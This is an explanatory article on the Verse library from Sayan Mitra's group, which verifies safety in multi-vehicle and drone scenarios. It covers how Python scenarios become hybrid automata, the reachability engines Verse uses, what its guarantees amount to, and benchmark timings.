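# Sayan Mitra and the Verse library for verifying scenarios with several vehicles or aircraft

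## Sayan Mitra and the problem Verse was built to solve

Verse is an open-source Python library for checking whether vehicles that make their own decisions can endanger one another. A user describes a few cars or drones, the lanes or air corridors they follow, and what each can observe of the others. Verse computes where all of them could be over a fixed period and checks whether a safety condition can fail, such as two drones always staying at least a metre apart. Yangge Li, Haoqing Zhu, Katherine Braught, Keyi Shen and Sayan Mitra, all at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, presented the library in Paris in 2023 at Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a conference on using algorithms to prove that programs and machines behave correctly.

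The library comes out of Mitra's Reliable Autonomy Research Group. His faculty page, Illinois ECE's *Sayan Mitra*, lists a 2007 doctorate from MIT under Nancy Lynch, with a thesis titled "A Verification Framework for Hybrid Systems". In a hybrid system, software switches from one decision to another while physical quantities such as speed vary smoothly. Most of Mitra's later work concerns such systems. MIT Press published his textbook, *Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, in February 2021. Cyber-physical systems, such as pacemakers and driverless cars, use software to control a physical process. According to Roehrs (2021), in *Mitra publishes new textbook on verification techniques*, he wanted the book to bridge a gap in university teaching, because computer science students tend to be uneasy with differential equations and electrical engineering students with automata and logic. Since 2026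 he has also directed the Center for Autonomy, the Illinois hub for research and teaching in autonomy and robotics.

### What safety verification computes

A reachable set contains all the states a system can get into from a given set of starting states. For example, suppose a car starts between 0 and 1 m along a straight road and drives at a steady speed between 9 and 10 m/s. After 2 seconds, the car has reached 0 + 9 × 2 = 18 m if it started at the rearmost point and drove at the lowest speed, and 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 m if it started at the foremost point and drove at the highest speed. Every other combination lands in between, so the car's reachable set at 2 seconds is the interval from 18 to 21 m.

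The car never reverses, so it can't reach an obstacle at 25 m at any point in the two seconds. If the obstacle is at 20 m, some combinations of starting position and speed cause a collision and others don't, so the scenario can't be called safe.

A simulation tests one combination of starting position and speed at a time. A car that starts at 0.2 m with a speed of 9.3 m/s ends at 18.8 m, and one that starts at 0.5 m with 9.5 m/s ends at 19.5 m. An engineer who tried only those two runs would see no collision with the obstacle at 20 m, but a car that starts at 0.9 m with 9.8 m/s ends at 20.5 m. More runs make such a miss less likely, but any finite number leaves infinitely many combinations untested, whereas the interval covers them all. With one car on a straight road, the worst case is obvious and two runs at the extremes would be enough. When vehicles steer, brake and react to one another,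 the worst starting point may be anywhere.

This had already motivated Mitra's earlier work. Gudeman (2014), in *Mitra develops verification tool for trustworthy cyber-physical systems*, wrote that laboratory tests could cover only a finite number of outcomes and struggled with new behaviour after deployment. *Data-driven verification*, a set of slides from a University of Illinois verification course, describes the alternative as asking whether the system has any behaviour that violates the requirement within a given time. A "yes" comes with a trace of the bug, which helps the designer fix it, while a "no" amounts to a safety proof that can go towards certification.

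If the car now brakes once it reaches 15 m, it has two modes, cruising and braking, and its position and speed evolve differently in each. This model is a hybrid automaton because its state combines discrete modes, which change in jumps, with continuous quantities that evolve over time. The condition that allows a jump is called the guard, here "position at least 15 m". A reset is the rule that updates the continuous quantities when the jump happens. The car needs no reset because its position and speed stay the same at the instant it starts braking. Mitra's *Modeling Cyberphysical Systems* uses a bouncing ball as an example that does need one. When the ball's height is zero and it is moving downward, its velocity *v* becomes −*cv*, so it leaves the ground at *c* times its former speed.

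Decisions complicate the calculation. After 1.5 seconds, the slowest car is at 13.5 m and still cruising, while the fastest passed 15 m a tenth of a second ago and is slowing down. From then on, the analysis must cover both a cruising branch and a braking branch, each with its own set of positions.

Exact answers are often impossible to compute anyway. In *Reachability analysis*, Mitra discusses a 1995 result by Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya about hybrid automata in which each quantity's rate of change stays between two constants. These automata are about as simple as the car on its road. Even so, no algorithm can decide for every automaton of this class whether it ever enters a given mode, because such an algorithm would also solve a version of the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops. Mitra concludes that the problem should be relaxed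 by analyzing behavior only up to a fixed time and accepting an approximation.

The approximation has to be an over-approximation, though, which is a computed set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. Suppose the car can be anywhere from 18 to 21 m at 2 seconds, and a tool returns 17 to 22 m. An obstacle at 25 m lies outside the computed interval, so the car can't be there and the verdict "safe" is correct. An obstacle at 21.5 m lies inside the computed interval although the car can't reach it by then, so the tool raises a false alarm. A loose over-approximation can therefore keep the tool from proving that a safe scenario is safe, but it won't cause the tool to declare an unsafe one safe.

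Mitra also applies the method to a more realistic example, in which a car travels at anywhere from 70 to 85 mph near another vehicle whose acceleration is uncertain. An earlier tool from his group certified that the two could not collide for one range of accelerations, but found a corner case in which they do when the range was widened.

### The usability argument

By 2023, tools for hybrid systems had analysed linear models with thousands of continuous dimensions and nonlinear models inspired by industrial applications. Yet most of their users were still specialists in formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with mathematical proofs about systems. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Verse*, the preprint of their CAV paper, "We conjecture that usability is one of the key barriers." Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) put this more firmly in a later article, also cited as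 *Verse*, calling the usability barrier "a primary reason" for limited adoption.

Part of the barrier is the input language. SpaceEx, a well-known tool, uses a custom XML format, while Flow\* and dReach take text files of equations and constraints. So an engineer who has already programmed a vehicle must describe it again in a notation that nothing else in the project uses, and keep the two descriptions consistent.

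Some newer tools accept models in general-purpose programming languages, such as Hylaa in Python and JuliaReach in Julia. But Li and colleagues argue that changing the language doesn't remove the harder part of the barrier, because these tools still treat the whole system as one set of equations or one automaton. The user has to write out the system's modes as a graph, with a guard and a reset on each arrow.

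This is manageable for one vehicle but impractical for several, because a mode of the whole system is a combination of every vehicle's modes. If each vehicle can cruise, brake or stand still, *N* vehicles have 3^*N* combinations. In the 2026 article, the automaton for a line of four such vehicles has 81 modes and 189 transitions. With lane changes, the automaton for just two cars on a three-lane road has 11,025 modes and 122,580 transitions. That is too large to draw by hand, and the researchers used a program to generate it for JuliaReach. The guards also include the geometry of the road, so a new road requires a new graph.

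To simulate the same traffic, by contrast, people give each vehicle a decision function and a rule of motion, put several vehicles on a map, and run the program. They never write out the combinations of modes in the code. Li and colleagues made this contrast in 2023, and Verse is more or less designed around it. The user writes something close to a simulation, and the library derives the automaton.

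Mitra had set out the wider aim two years earlier in a talk to a cybersecurity workshop, *Towards Continuous Assurance for Autonomy Software* (Mitra, 2021). He described the development of an autonomous system as a loop. Developers give a verification engine their code, their data, a model of the environment and a list of requirements. The engine returns either a proof or a counterexample, the developers make changes, and the loop starts again. Speed matters because a proof that takes specialists a year of modelling is of little use to a team that changes its software every week. Mitra asked how quickly the loop can be completed when the code, the data or the environment changes.

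Mitra drew his evidence from ordinary software. Infer, a program prover used on mobile apps such as WhatsApp, checked each code change in about 10 to 15 minutes, and each month developers fixed hundreds of the bugs it reported. At Amazon Web Services, developers wrote specifications and proofs themselves. Four years of experience there suggested that the benefit of using one language for both code and specifications outweighed the loss of expressive power from not using temporal logic, a specialist notation for statements about time. Mitra concluded that verification has to work through what is already part of the developer's routine, and that new languages and formalisms are "non-starters".

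For vehicles, the analogy works well for decision logic, which is a program like any other, but less well for motion. Checking an app requires only the app, but checking a car also requires a model of how the car moves, which a friendlier language doesn't supply. Engineers may also have stayed away for reasons unrelated to notation, such as slow analysis or too many false alarms. So "conjecture" still seems the right word for the claim about adoption, though the description of the chore is hard to dispute.

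### From C2E2 to Verse

Verse is the latest in a line of tools from Mitra and his collaborators, each of which made some part of modelling easier. The first, C2E2, grew out of a 2013 paper by Parasara Sridhar Duggirala, Mitra and Mahesh Viswanathan, and the tool paper followed in 2015. C2E2 simulates a trajectory and widens it by a bound on how far neighbouring trajectories can drift from it, so that finitely many simulations cover every starting state. By 2014 the group had worked with NASA on software for parallel landings, in which aircraft approach the runway closer together than the rules then allowed. Gudeman reported that the analysis had to prove that an alarm sounds before any potential safety violation.

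C2E2 needed equations, and producing them could mean simplifying the system, as in an example from University of Illinois course slides. The example is a public benchmark for a car engine's control software, built in Simulink, an industrial modelling program. Before C2E2 could analyse the model, someone had to replace its look-up tables with fitted polynomials, its delays with simple filters and its digital controller with a continuous one. C2E2 then became the first tool to verify the benchmark's requirements, including that the ratio of air to fuel stays within a given range, though only for the simplified model.

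DryVR, which Chuchu Fan, Bolun Qi, Mitra and Viswanathan presented in 2017, removed the need for equations. It accepted a simulator as a black box and learned from sample runs how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate. The user still had to supply the graph of modes.

Two more tools came shortly before Verse. SceneChecker (2021), by Hussein Sibai, Li and Mitra, uses symmetry to avoid repeating work when vehicles perform similar manoeuvres in different places. NeuReach (2022), by Dawei Sun and Mitra, learns reachable sets from simulations and represents them with neural networks.

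Verse largely builds on this earlier work. It includes DryVR and NeuReach as interchangeable reachability engines, the routines that compute how a set of states evolves while no mode changes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that on a single vehicle with a single mode, Verse performs the same as whichever engine the user has chosen. The new part is the layer above the engines, which constructs the automaton from separate descriptions of the vehicles, the map and the sensors. This layer in effect builds the graph of modes, the one task that DryVR had left to the user.

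NASA funded the work through its University Leadership Initiative, which also sponsors AVIATE, an Illinois-based centre for autonomous vehicles in air transportation. Mitra lists AVIATE among his projects on his University of Illinois page, *Sayan Mitra*. NASA's funding helps to explain why drones feature as prominently as cars in the examples.

The 2023 paper described the library and sketched the mathematics behind it. Li, Braught, Alex Yuan and Mitra gave the full formal semantics in a 2026 article, which defines exactly what a scenario means and proves that the automaton Verse derives from it behaves identically. They also break the modelling problem down further. Users should be able to write a vehicle's decisions without reference to any particular road, but the road must rule out impossible manoeuvres, such as a move into a lane that doesn't exist. Vehicles should act on what their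 sensors detect, since no real car knows the full state of the traffic around it. The analysis must also remain feasible as the number of vehicles and modes grows.

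## How a Python scenario becomes a hybrid automaton

In their 2026 article, Li and colleagues explain the translation with a straight two-lane road where a car moves left when it catches up with the car ahead. Lane 1 runs from (0, 0) to (100, 0). Lane 2, on its left, runs from (0, 4) to (100, 4).

### The map

A car can start a lane change anywhere along the road, so the map contains infinitely many lane-change paths. Verse groups all the paths into four track modes: T0 for driving along lane 1, T1 for driving along lane 2, M01 for every change from lane 1 to lane 2, and M10 for every change back.

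A function called Tk turns a position and a track mode into an actual path. For T0 and T1 it returns the line along the lane, wherever the car is. For M01, a car at position (*w*₁, *w*₂) gets the path

(*w*₁ − *w*₂ + 4*s*, 4*s*), with *s* running from 0 to 1.

A car at (10, 0) that switches left therefore gets a path that starts there, passes through (12, 2) and ends at (14, 4) in lane 2. A car already at (11, 1) gets the same path, because 11 − 1 is also 10, and joins it a quarter of the way along. The formula always gives a path through the car's position. The car may stray from the path, because it is only a reference for the steering.

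Each car also has an internal mode (Cruise, SwitchLeft or SwitchRight) that records its current intention. When the intention changes, a second function, Nx, gives the new track mode.

| Current track mode | Change of internal mode | New track mode |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Cruise to SwitchLeft | M01 |
| T1 | Cruise to SwitchRight | M10 |
| T0 or M10 | any mode to Cruise | T0 |
| T1 or M01 | any mode to Cruise | T1 |

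Nx is a partial function, so some inputs have no output. The table has no row for switching right from lane 1, so a car can't do it. A car halfway through a change to lane 2 can't turn back either, because the only way out of M01 leads to T1. Whoever writes the map sets these limits without changing the car's code.

The library represents Nx with two helpers, `h`, which returns the new track mode, and `h_exist`, which checks whether there is one. Users don't have to fill in the table by hand for a real road. According to Verse's *Maps*, the library can import road networks in OpenDRIVE, a standard file format, and work out the lanes, their widths and the permitted changes.

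### Decision logic

Here is the core of the highway car's logic, shortened and adapted to any number of other cars. `ego` is the car making the decision, and `new` is a copy of its state that the code edits.

```python
if ego.agent_mode == Cruise:
    if any(car.track_mode == ego.track_mode
           and 6 < car.x - ego.x < 8 for car in others):
        if road.h_exist(ego.track_mode, Cruise, SwitchLeft):
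            new.agent_mode = SwitchLeft
            new.track_mode = road.h(ego.track_mode, Cruise, SwitchLeft)

if ego.agent_mode == SwitchLeft and ego.y >= 2.5:
    new.agent_mode = Cruise
    new.track_mode = road.h(ego.track_mode, SwitchLeft, Cruise)
```

Verse verifies a scenario without running this code. As Verse's *Parser* explains, the parser walks through the program's syntax tree and stores each variable's defining expression instead of its value. It substitutes these expressions into one another until each mode change has a single condition. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, can then test whether that condition can hold.

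Li and colleagues described in 2023 how the code maps onto the automaton. A test on a mode gives the mode where a transition starts, and an assignment to a mode gives the mode where it ends. Tests on continuous quantities become the transition's guard, and assignments to them become its reset.

For a car in lane 1, the first block above yields a change from (Cruise, T0) to (SwitchLeft, M01). Its guard requires another car in lane 1 to be between 6 and 8 m ahead. The second block yields a change from (SwitchLeft, M01) to (Cruise, T1), with the guard *y* ≥ 2.5, so the car starts following lane 2 once it is a little more than halfway across. No line assigns a new position or speed, so the resets leave both unchanged.

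The parser turns `any` into a chain of "or" and `all` into a chain of "and", with one link for each of the other agents. This saves a lot of work. For their comparison with JuliaReach, Li and colleagues had to supply convex guards, meaning that a straight line between any two points of a guard stays inside it. "Some vehicle ahead is within 18 m" is not convex, and splitting it into convex pieces for a line of four vehicles gives 351 transitions. The researchers reduced this to 189 by using the fact that only the vehicle directly ahead matters. They also had to add conditions that force a car to change lane as soon as its guard holds. When they left these out, JuliaReach's analysis included a car that never changed lane, and the tool correctly reported that it crashed.

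Verse also handles `if` statements slightly differently. In ordinary Python, when two `if` statements both assign a mode, the later assignment replaces the earlier one, but Verse follows both. The tutorial file *dl_sec2.py* uses this for a drone that finds another drone ahead on its track. One `if` checks whether the map has a track above, and the next checks whether it has one below. On the middle track both conditions are true. An ordinary run would keep only the descent, but Verse analyses the climb as well.

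Verse supports a fairly small subset of Python. Its troubleshooting guide rules out NumPy functions, print statements and all loops other than `any` and `all`, and recommends against `else`. An engineer may well need to rewrite an existing controller to fit these limits.

Some legal code makes the analysis run forever. Verse can change modes before any time passes, so a rule such as "if the altitude is at most 50, climb" fires repeatedly at the same instant. The guide suggests also testing the current mode. Over-approximation can cause a less obvious loop. Suppose a vehicle switches to mode N when *x* < 40 and to mode M when *x* > 50. The real vehicle can't be in both regions at once, but the box that Verse computes around its possible positions may touch both, and the analysis then switches back and forth forever. The guide suggests moving the thresholds further apart, for instance to 30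 and 50.

### Sensors and compatibility checks

A car's decision logic receives information about other cars only through a sensor. Formally, a sensor takes the full state of every agent and returns the set of observations that the car might receive. An imprecise distance sensor, for instance, could return every value from 10 to 12 m. According to Verse's *Scenario*, if the user doesn't supply a sensor, the default sensor gives every agent the exact state of all the others.

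A custom sensor needs separate code for simulation and verification, according to Verse's *Sensor*. In simulation, it returns single numbers, with noise added as a random error. In verification, it returns intervals, and noise widens each interval at both ends.

Users have to get those intervals right themselves, and it is easy to make mistakes. In the same documentation, the worked example's formula for the smallest and largest distance between two agents is wrong when the other agent is ahead. If one car is between *x* = 0 and 1 and the other is between 10 and 11 in the same lane, they are 9 to 11 m apart, but the formula gives a minimum of 11 and a maximum of 9. A guard check that relies on such an interval could miss a lane change, which would make a "safe" verdict unreliable.

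Verse runs two compatibility checks when it assembles a scenario, but neither would catch this mistake. One, input/output compatibility, requires an agent's logic to use only variables that its sensor supplies. If the sensor reports only distance and the car's own state, a car that decides by distance alone passes, but one whose code reads the other car's speed fails.

Map compatibility has three parts:

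- The agent and the map must share a workspace, so a drone that flies in three dimensions can't use a flat road map.
- The map must recognise all of the agent's internal modes and provide all of its track modes.
- Nx must permit every mode change that the agent's logic could make, and must assign the same track mode that the logic claims.

This lets a user write the code for a car once and use it on several roads, as long as the roads use the same names for their track modes.

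The 2026 definitions are more general than those of 2023, which required all agents to share one sensor and have identical sets of state variables. Each agent now has its own sensor and set of state variables.

### From separate agents to one automaton

Each joint mode of the automaton consists of every agent's internal mode and track mode. The joint continuous state consists of all the agents' positions, speeds and other quantities. While the joint mode stays the same, each agent moves according to its own simulator or equations.

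Li and colleagues allow a change from one joint mode to another only under four conditions:

1. One agent changes its mode.
2. All the other agents keep theirs.
3. At least one observation that the agent's sensor could return satisfies its guard.
4. Nx permits the change and assigns the new track mode.

The third condition handles sensor noise cautiously. If a car is 8.3 m behind another and its sensor may be off by half a metre, it might read 7.9 m and change lane, or read 8.4 m and stay in its lane, so the automaton includes both cases. The fourth condition, which keeps cars out of lanes that don't exist, is new in the 2026 article. The reset after a lane change affects only the agent that changed lane.

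Li and colleagues show in Theorem 4.1 that this automaton describes the scenario faithfully. They first define a run of the scenario without using joint modes. Time advances in fixed-length steps, during which every agent moves by its own rule. Between two steps, one agent changes mode based on what its sensor could report and a move that the map permits. They then prove that if all agents pass both compatibility checks, every run of the scenario corresponds to exactly one execution of the automaton, and vice versa. Both therefore reach the same states, and the scenario meets a safety condition exactly when the automaton does.

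The proof combines the agents' separate states into one joint state. This loses no information, so the proof only has to compare single steps of the scenario and the automaton. Motion agrees because the automaton uses the agents' own rules of motion, and mode changes agree because the requirements on a run restate the four conditions above. Repeating the comparison at each step covers a run of any length. The proof needs the compatibility checks because, without them, a guard could depend on, for example, a speed that no sensor supplied, and the automaton's guard would then have no definite meaning.

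This is all straightforward, since the automaton's parts come directly from the scenario's. The theorem covers the definitions, not the Python code that implements them, so a bug in the parser could still produce the wrong automaton. But someone who draws an automaton by hand has no such guarantee that it matches the vehicles they meant to model.

Real vehicles may also decide at the same instant, but the automaton moves one agent at a time. It represents simultaneous decisions by including both orders, A before B and B before A, with no time in between. By Proposition 4.2, the order can't matter if no agent's reset changes a variable that another agent observes. B then observes the same values whether or not A has already moved, so both orders end in the same state as a simultaneous move would. If a reset does change such a variable, the orders may end in different states, and Verse explores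 both.

The condition looks incomplete, though. A reset writes only continuous quantities, but a transition also changes the agent's mode, which other agents may read. Suppose two drones, A and B, each leave their track when the other is close and on the same track. If A leaves first, B no longer shares a track with it, so B's guard fails and B stays. If B leaves first, A stays. Neither order produces the outcome where both swerve at once, possibly into each other. Requiring that agents not read one another's modes would repair the proposition, but it would exclude the highway car, whose code compares track modes.

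### Published encounters

The main example from 2023 has two drones on three figure-eight tracks stacked one above another. A drone that gets too close to another on its own track moves to the track above or below. Li and colleagues first simulated the encounter from a single starting state. The red drone approached the blue one on the middle track and could move up or down, which made two branches. They then verified the scenario for a set of starting states, from which either drone might give way, and this produced four branches. Verse proved three of them safe. In the fourth, which the simulation had not shown, the blue drone moved down to avoid the red one and violated the safety condition.

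Users write one or more safety conditions for a scenario as Python `assert` statements. In another example, two drones fly along straight corridors stacked vertically, and only one of them avoids other drones. Verse proved that they stay at least a metre apart. The researchers then added a third drone and a forbidden box of airspace. The separation condition still held, but the avoiding drone entered the box when it dodged downwards, though dodging upwards was still safe. The user can extract the sequence of mode changes that led to the violation, which makes it fairly clear what to fix.

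A user can change the road in a scenario by editing one line of code. Li and colleagues put three cars on a map with three straight lanes. One car could change lanes, and the other two drove at constant speed. Verse proved that the cars stay at least a metre apart. With the same cars on curved lanes, the analysis found a possible violation after the first car merged left. This may be a false alarm, but it is still useful because it would be hard to tell from the car's code that a bend could make a difference.

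The researchers also tested the straight road again with a sensor error of up to 0.5 m in the positions of the other cars. Verse widens those positions by 0.5 m in each direction when it checks guards. With the guard from the highway example, a car might change lane at any true gap between 5.5 and 8.5 m, instead of 6 to 8 m. The lane change can therefore begin over a longer stretch of road, which enlarges the set of positions the car might reach. The noise has no other effect on the car, because agents use sensed positions only to decide whether to change mode.

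Each agent's rule of motion uses only that agent's own state, which firmly limits what Verse can model. It can model a car that brakes when the gap falls below 18 m, because braking is a mode, but not cruise control that continuously adjusts the car's acceleration to its neighbour's position. Li and colleagues list such coupled motion among what their formalism leaves out. In principle, a user could approximate it by having the car read the gap at regular intervals and reset its acceleration each time, since a reset may use sensed values. But in a test on a single system, the researchers found that treating every sensor reading as a mode change made the results much less precise.

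## How Verse computes reachable sets, and how fast and precise it is

After Verse derives the automaton from a scenario, it builds an execution tree, a branching record of the sets of states the automaton can reach. Each vertex holds a joint mode and a set of continuous states. The root holds the scenario's initial mode and states.

### Building the tree

Verse stores these sets as hyperrectangles, which are boxes with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Take again the car that brakes once it reaches 15 m. Its starting box has a position of 0 to 1 m and a speed of 9 to 10 m/s. With a time step of half a second (real runs use shorter ones, such as 0.1 s), the analysis goes as follows:

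1. The reachability engine computes where the box goes in one time step. The car is between 9 and 11 m after 1 second and between 13.5 and 16 m after 1.5 seconds.
2. Verse tests which guards the box touches. At 1 second the whole box is short of 15 m, so the car can only keep cruising. At 1.5 seconds part of the box is past 15 m.
3. Verse keeps the part of the box that satisfies the guard, from 15 to 16 m, and applies the reset. Here the reset changes nothing.
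4. It adds a branch to the tree, with the mode "braking" and the new box. Another branch follows the cars that are still cruising.
5. It checks the safety assertions at each new vertex, then repeats the process from there.

With several vehicles, the engine moves each one by its own rule of motion, and the guards compare the vehicles' boxes. In *Parallelization and Incremental Algorithms in the Verse Hybrid System Verification Library*, Zhu (2023) explains that the engine computes all the states reached during a step as well as those at its end, so a car can't pass through an obstacle undetected between two time points.

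The braking box in the example includes a state that no car can reach. One corner is a car at 16 m with a speed of 9 m/s, which would have had to start at 2.5 m. Only the faster cars have got as far as 16 m, but a box can't represent this because it bounds each variable separately. The extra states can't make Verse miss a collision, but they accumulate.

The tree stops at a time limit that the user sets, so a "safe" verdict for 20 seconds doesn't apply to anything after that. Li and colleagues suggested in 2023 that Verse could verify scenarios beyond the limit by checking whether new reachable sets fall inside ones it has already explored. If they all do, the system can't reach any new states later.

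### The reachability engines

DryVR, the engine behind most of Verse's published results, runs simulations from several starting states in the same mode. It uses them to look for constants *K* and *γ* such that two trajectories that start a distance *d* apart are never more than

*d* × *K* × e^(*γt*)

apart after *t* seconds. Suppose *K* is 1.2 and *γ* is 0.3. Two cars that start 0.1 m apart are then at most 0.1 × 1.2 × e^0.6 ≈ 0.22 m apart after 2 seconds. So DryVR can simulate one car, add a margin of 0.22 m around its state at 2 seconds, and thereby cover every car that started within 0.1 m of it.

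DryVR finds the constants by dividing the distance between two simulated trajectories by their starting distance, taking the logarithm, and plotting it against time. The bound holds wherever the plotted points are on or below a straight line with slope *γ* and intercept ln *K*. DryVR solves a linear program to find the line on or above all the points that is lowest at the end of the period, since a lower line gives tighter sets. It can also fit a separate slope for each stretch of time.

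A line above all the sampled points may still be below points that DryVR didn't sample. Its developers proved that with at least (1/*ε*) ln(1/*δ*) independent samples, less than a fraction *ε* of points are above the line, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If both *ε* and *δ* are 1%, that takes 461 samples. They also tested bounds for dozens of modes against 1,000 new simulations each. Bounds learned from more than 10 simulations were correct at 96% of the test points, and those from more than 20 at over 99.9%.

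In *NeuReach*, Sun and Mitra (2022) instead train a neural network that takes a starting set and a time and returns the shape of an ellipsoid around a simulated central trajectory. Training penalises the network for sampled trajectories that fall outside the ellipsoid and for large ellipsoids. The trained network can return a set for a new starting region almost immediately, in about 0.3 milliseconds for one system with eight variables.

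Verse gets little benefit from this because it trains a network for each mode. In the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, two cars on a straight road took 204 s with NeuReach, including training, and 3.8 s with DryVR. Three cars on an imported racetrack took 2,003 s with NeuReach and 41 s with DryVR. NeuReach's looser sets touched guards that DryVR's did not, so Verse explored 49 discrete states instead of 7. The looser sets are a bit surprising, since Sun and Mitra had found NeuReach's sets tighter than DryVR's when both learned from the same data. This may be partly because Verse accepts only boxes from its engines, and a box around an ellipsoid is larger than the ellipsoid.

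Mixed-monotone decomposition requires equations instead of simulations, and it allows for bounded disturbances. Li and colleagues give an example with two quantities, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which grows more slowly when the other is large:

d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁(1.1 + *w*₁ − *x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂)

d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₂(4 + *w*₂ − 3*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The disturbances *w*₁ and *w*₂ can take any value from −0.1 to 0.1. To get a lower bound on *x*₁, the method uses the lowest *w*₁ and the upper bound on *x*₂. For the upper bound, it uses the highest *w*₁ and the lower bound on *x*₂. A single simulation of all four bounds then produces a box that contains every possible trajectory. The user has to work out the right combination of bounds by hand, which is easy here but could be hard for a realistic vehicle.

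### What a "safe" verdict guarantees

A "safe" verdict depends on three results of unequal strength. The translation from scenario to automaton is exact, by Theorem 4.1, and involves no sampling.

The tree search is sound, meaning that the tree contains every state the vehicles can reach within the time limit, as long as the engine's box for each time step contains every state they can reach in that step. Zhu proved this by induction on the number of steps. If the boxes contain every reachable state so far, then evolving them and following every guard they touch gives boxes that contain every state reachable in the next step.

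DryVR and NeuReach satisfy that condition only with high probability, because they learn from samples. NeuReach's theorem bounds its average error over randomly drawn starting sets, times and states, so the trajectory from a rare starting state can still leave the ellipsoid. The risk adds up over a large tree, where different vertices may rely on separately learned bounds.

So with either of these engines, a "safe" verdict is a statistical conclusion, not the proof that people usually expect from formal verification. This applies to the car and drone verdicts in the previous section, which Li and colleagues obtained with DryVR. I still expect a learned bound to find far more problems than a handful of simulations, since it covers the space between the samples. Mixed-monotone decomposition gives a firm guarantee, as long as the user's equations and decomposition are correct.

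### How long it takes

Li and colleagues timed their examples on a laptop in 2026. In the largest, which has seven cars on a five-lane road, Verse explored 37 discrete states in 90 s. According to Zhu's description of the same scenario, though, only three of the cars react to others. The other four stay in lane at constant speed.

Running time depends mostly on how many discrete states the analysis explores. Verse stops at the first failed assertion, so a short run can also mean that the scenario failed early. Analyzing three cars on the curved road took 9.2 s with exact sensors but 3.5 s with noisy ones, because the noisy version failed in its first discrete state.

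Engineers often verify a scenario, change something small and verify it again. To speed this up, Verse can store results in two caches. The first stores guard checks and resets, which Verse reuses only if the set, the guard and the reset are all identical. The second stores how sets evolve, and Verse can also reuse a result from a set that contains the new one. This is safe because everything reachable from the new set is also reachable from the set that contains it, but the result may be less precise.

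Li and colleagues tested the caches in 2023 on eight cars, three of which avoid others:

| Second run | Without caches | With caches |
|---|---|---|
| Same scenario again | 451 s | 55 s |
| One car changes lane at a gap of 4.5 m instead of 5 m | 422 s | 230 s |
| One car starts in a different place | 366 s | 350 s |

Caching saved almost no time when a car's starting position changed, even though about 73% of lookups found a cached result, the same share as when the researchers changed a car's decision logic. The failed lookups must have been for the results that took longest to compute. Zhu points out that a new starting position changes the joint state from the first moment, whereas a new decision rule changes nothing until a car uses it. He proposes recomputing results only for the vehicles that a change affects.

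Zhu also made the search parallel. Once the tree has branched, the branches don't depend on each other, so separate processor cores can work on them. His best-known figure is for a simulation of 12 cars at a four-way junction from a single starting state, where the time fell from 30 minutes to 8.5. The largest junction he verified for a whole set of starting states had nine cars, and the time fell from about 670 seconds to 155. Verifying larger ones took hours, so he left them out.

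Parallel search doesn't help when there are few branches. A scenario with two cars on a straight road took 28 s with it instead of 24 s, because starting the extra processes and passing data between them takes time. In a scenario with two thermostats that ended in 512 branches, parallel search cut the time from 274 to 49 s. Caching also saves less time when the search is parallel. When Zhu changed one car's decision logic in a seven-car scenario, parallel search cut the time from 334 to 153 s, and adding the cache only brought it down to 148 s.

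### The braking platoon

Li and colleagues designed a test in 2026 to show what Verse gains and loses by building the tree as it goes. A line of vehicles, each with the three modes from the earlier example, is cruising when the first one brakes at 2 m/s². Each of the others brakes when a vehicle ahead is within 18 m, so the braking spreads backwards. The safety condition requires every vehicle to stay at least 1 m behind the one ahead.

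JuliaReach received the complete automaton in advance. Both tools ran on the same machine and found every version safe. The researchers also recorded the smallest gap between neighbouring vehicles that each tool could certify.

| Vehicles | Mode combinations Verse visited | Verse time | JuliaReach time | Gap certified by Verse | Gap certified by JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 1.84 s | 77.5 s | 11.13 m | 11.88 m |
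| 3 | 7 of 27 | 6.22 s | 242.6 s | 7.70 m | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 21.5 s | 446.8 s | 4.26 m | 11.97 m |

Most combinations of modes never occur, and Verse is much faster because it doesn't construct them. For two cars changing lanes on a three-lane road, for example, Verse visited 5 combinations and took 5.6 s, while JuliaReach needed the full automaton of 11,025 modes and took 241 s. In the platoon, however, Verse was 42 times faster with two vehicles but only 21 times faster with four.

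The loss of precision is more serious. The true gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 m, but the gap that Verse can certify falls by about 3.4 m with each extra vehicle. If that continued, a fifth vehicle would bring it down to about 0.8 m, which is below the required 1 m, so Verse would raise a false alarm.

Boxes cause this because they discard the relationship between one vehicle's position and another's. Suppose the front vehicle stops between 30 and 33 m, and the one behind always stops 12 m short of it. The second vehicle then stops between 18 and 21 m. The two boxes alone allow the front vehicle to be at 30 m while the second is at 21 m, a gap of only 9 m. If a third vehicle brakes in response to the second, whose position now looks more uncertain than it is, the third vehicle's braking time and position become more uncertain too.

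### The ARCH benchmarks

Li and colleagues also compared Verse with JuliaReach and the MATLAB tool CORA on six standard problems from ARCH, a competition for hybrid-system verification tools. To measure precision, they put a box around the final reachable set, added up the lengths of its sides, and divided by the same sum for the starting set. A lower ratio means a more precise result. All the times below come from one machine, not the laptop used for the platoon.

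| Benchmark | Type | Size ratio: Verse | CORA | JuliaReach | Time: Verse | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSC01 | linear, 273 variables | 1.518 | 0.651 | 0.834 | 10.8 s | 23.7 s | 42.1 s |
| GBX01 (gearbox) | linear, hybrid | 1,915 | 17.6 | 2.18 | 10.6 s | 2.3 s | 9.7 s |
| CVDP23 | nonlinear | 1.075 | 0.498 | 1.006 | 0.63 s | 296.8 s | 8.4 s |
| LALO20 | nonlinear | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.86 s | 154.0 s | 13.4 s |
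| LOVO21 | nonlinear, hybrid | 15.1 | 19.4 | 1.14 | 5.1 s | 17.5 s | 3.5 s |
| SPRE22 | nonlinear, hybrid | 1.357 | 1.431 | 1.104 | 36.1 s | 21.0 s | 117.2 s |

Verse is the fastest on ISSC01, CVDP23 and LALO20, none of which has mode changes. It has the tightest final set only on LALO20. According to the article's summary of the results, Verse is also more precise on CVDP23, but its final set there is the loosest of the three. If the ratio is averaged over the whole run instead, Verse is the loosest on every benchmark except LALO20.

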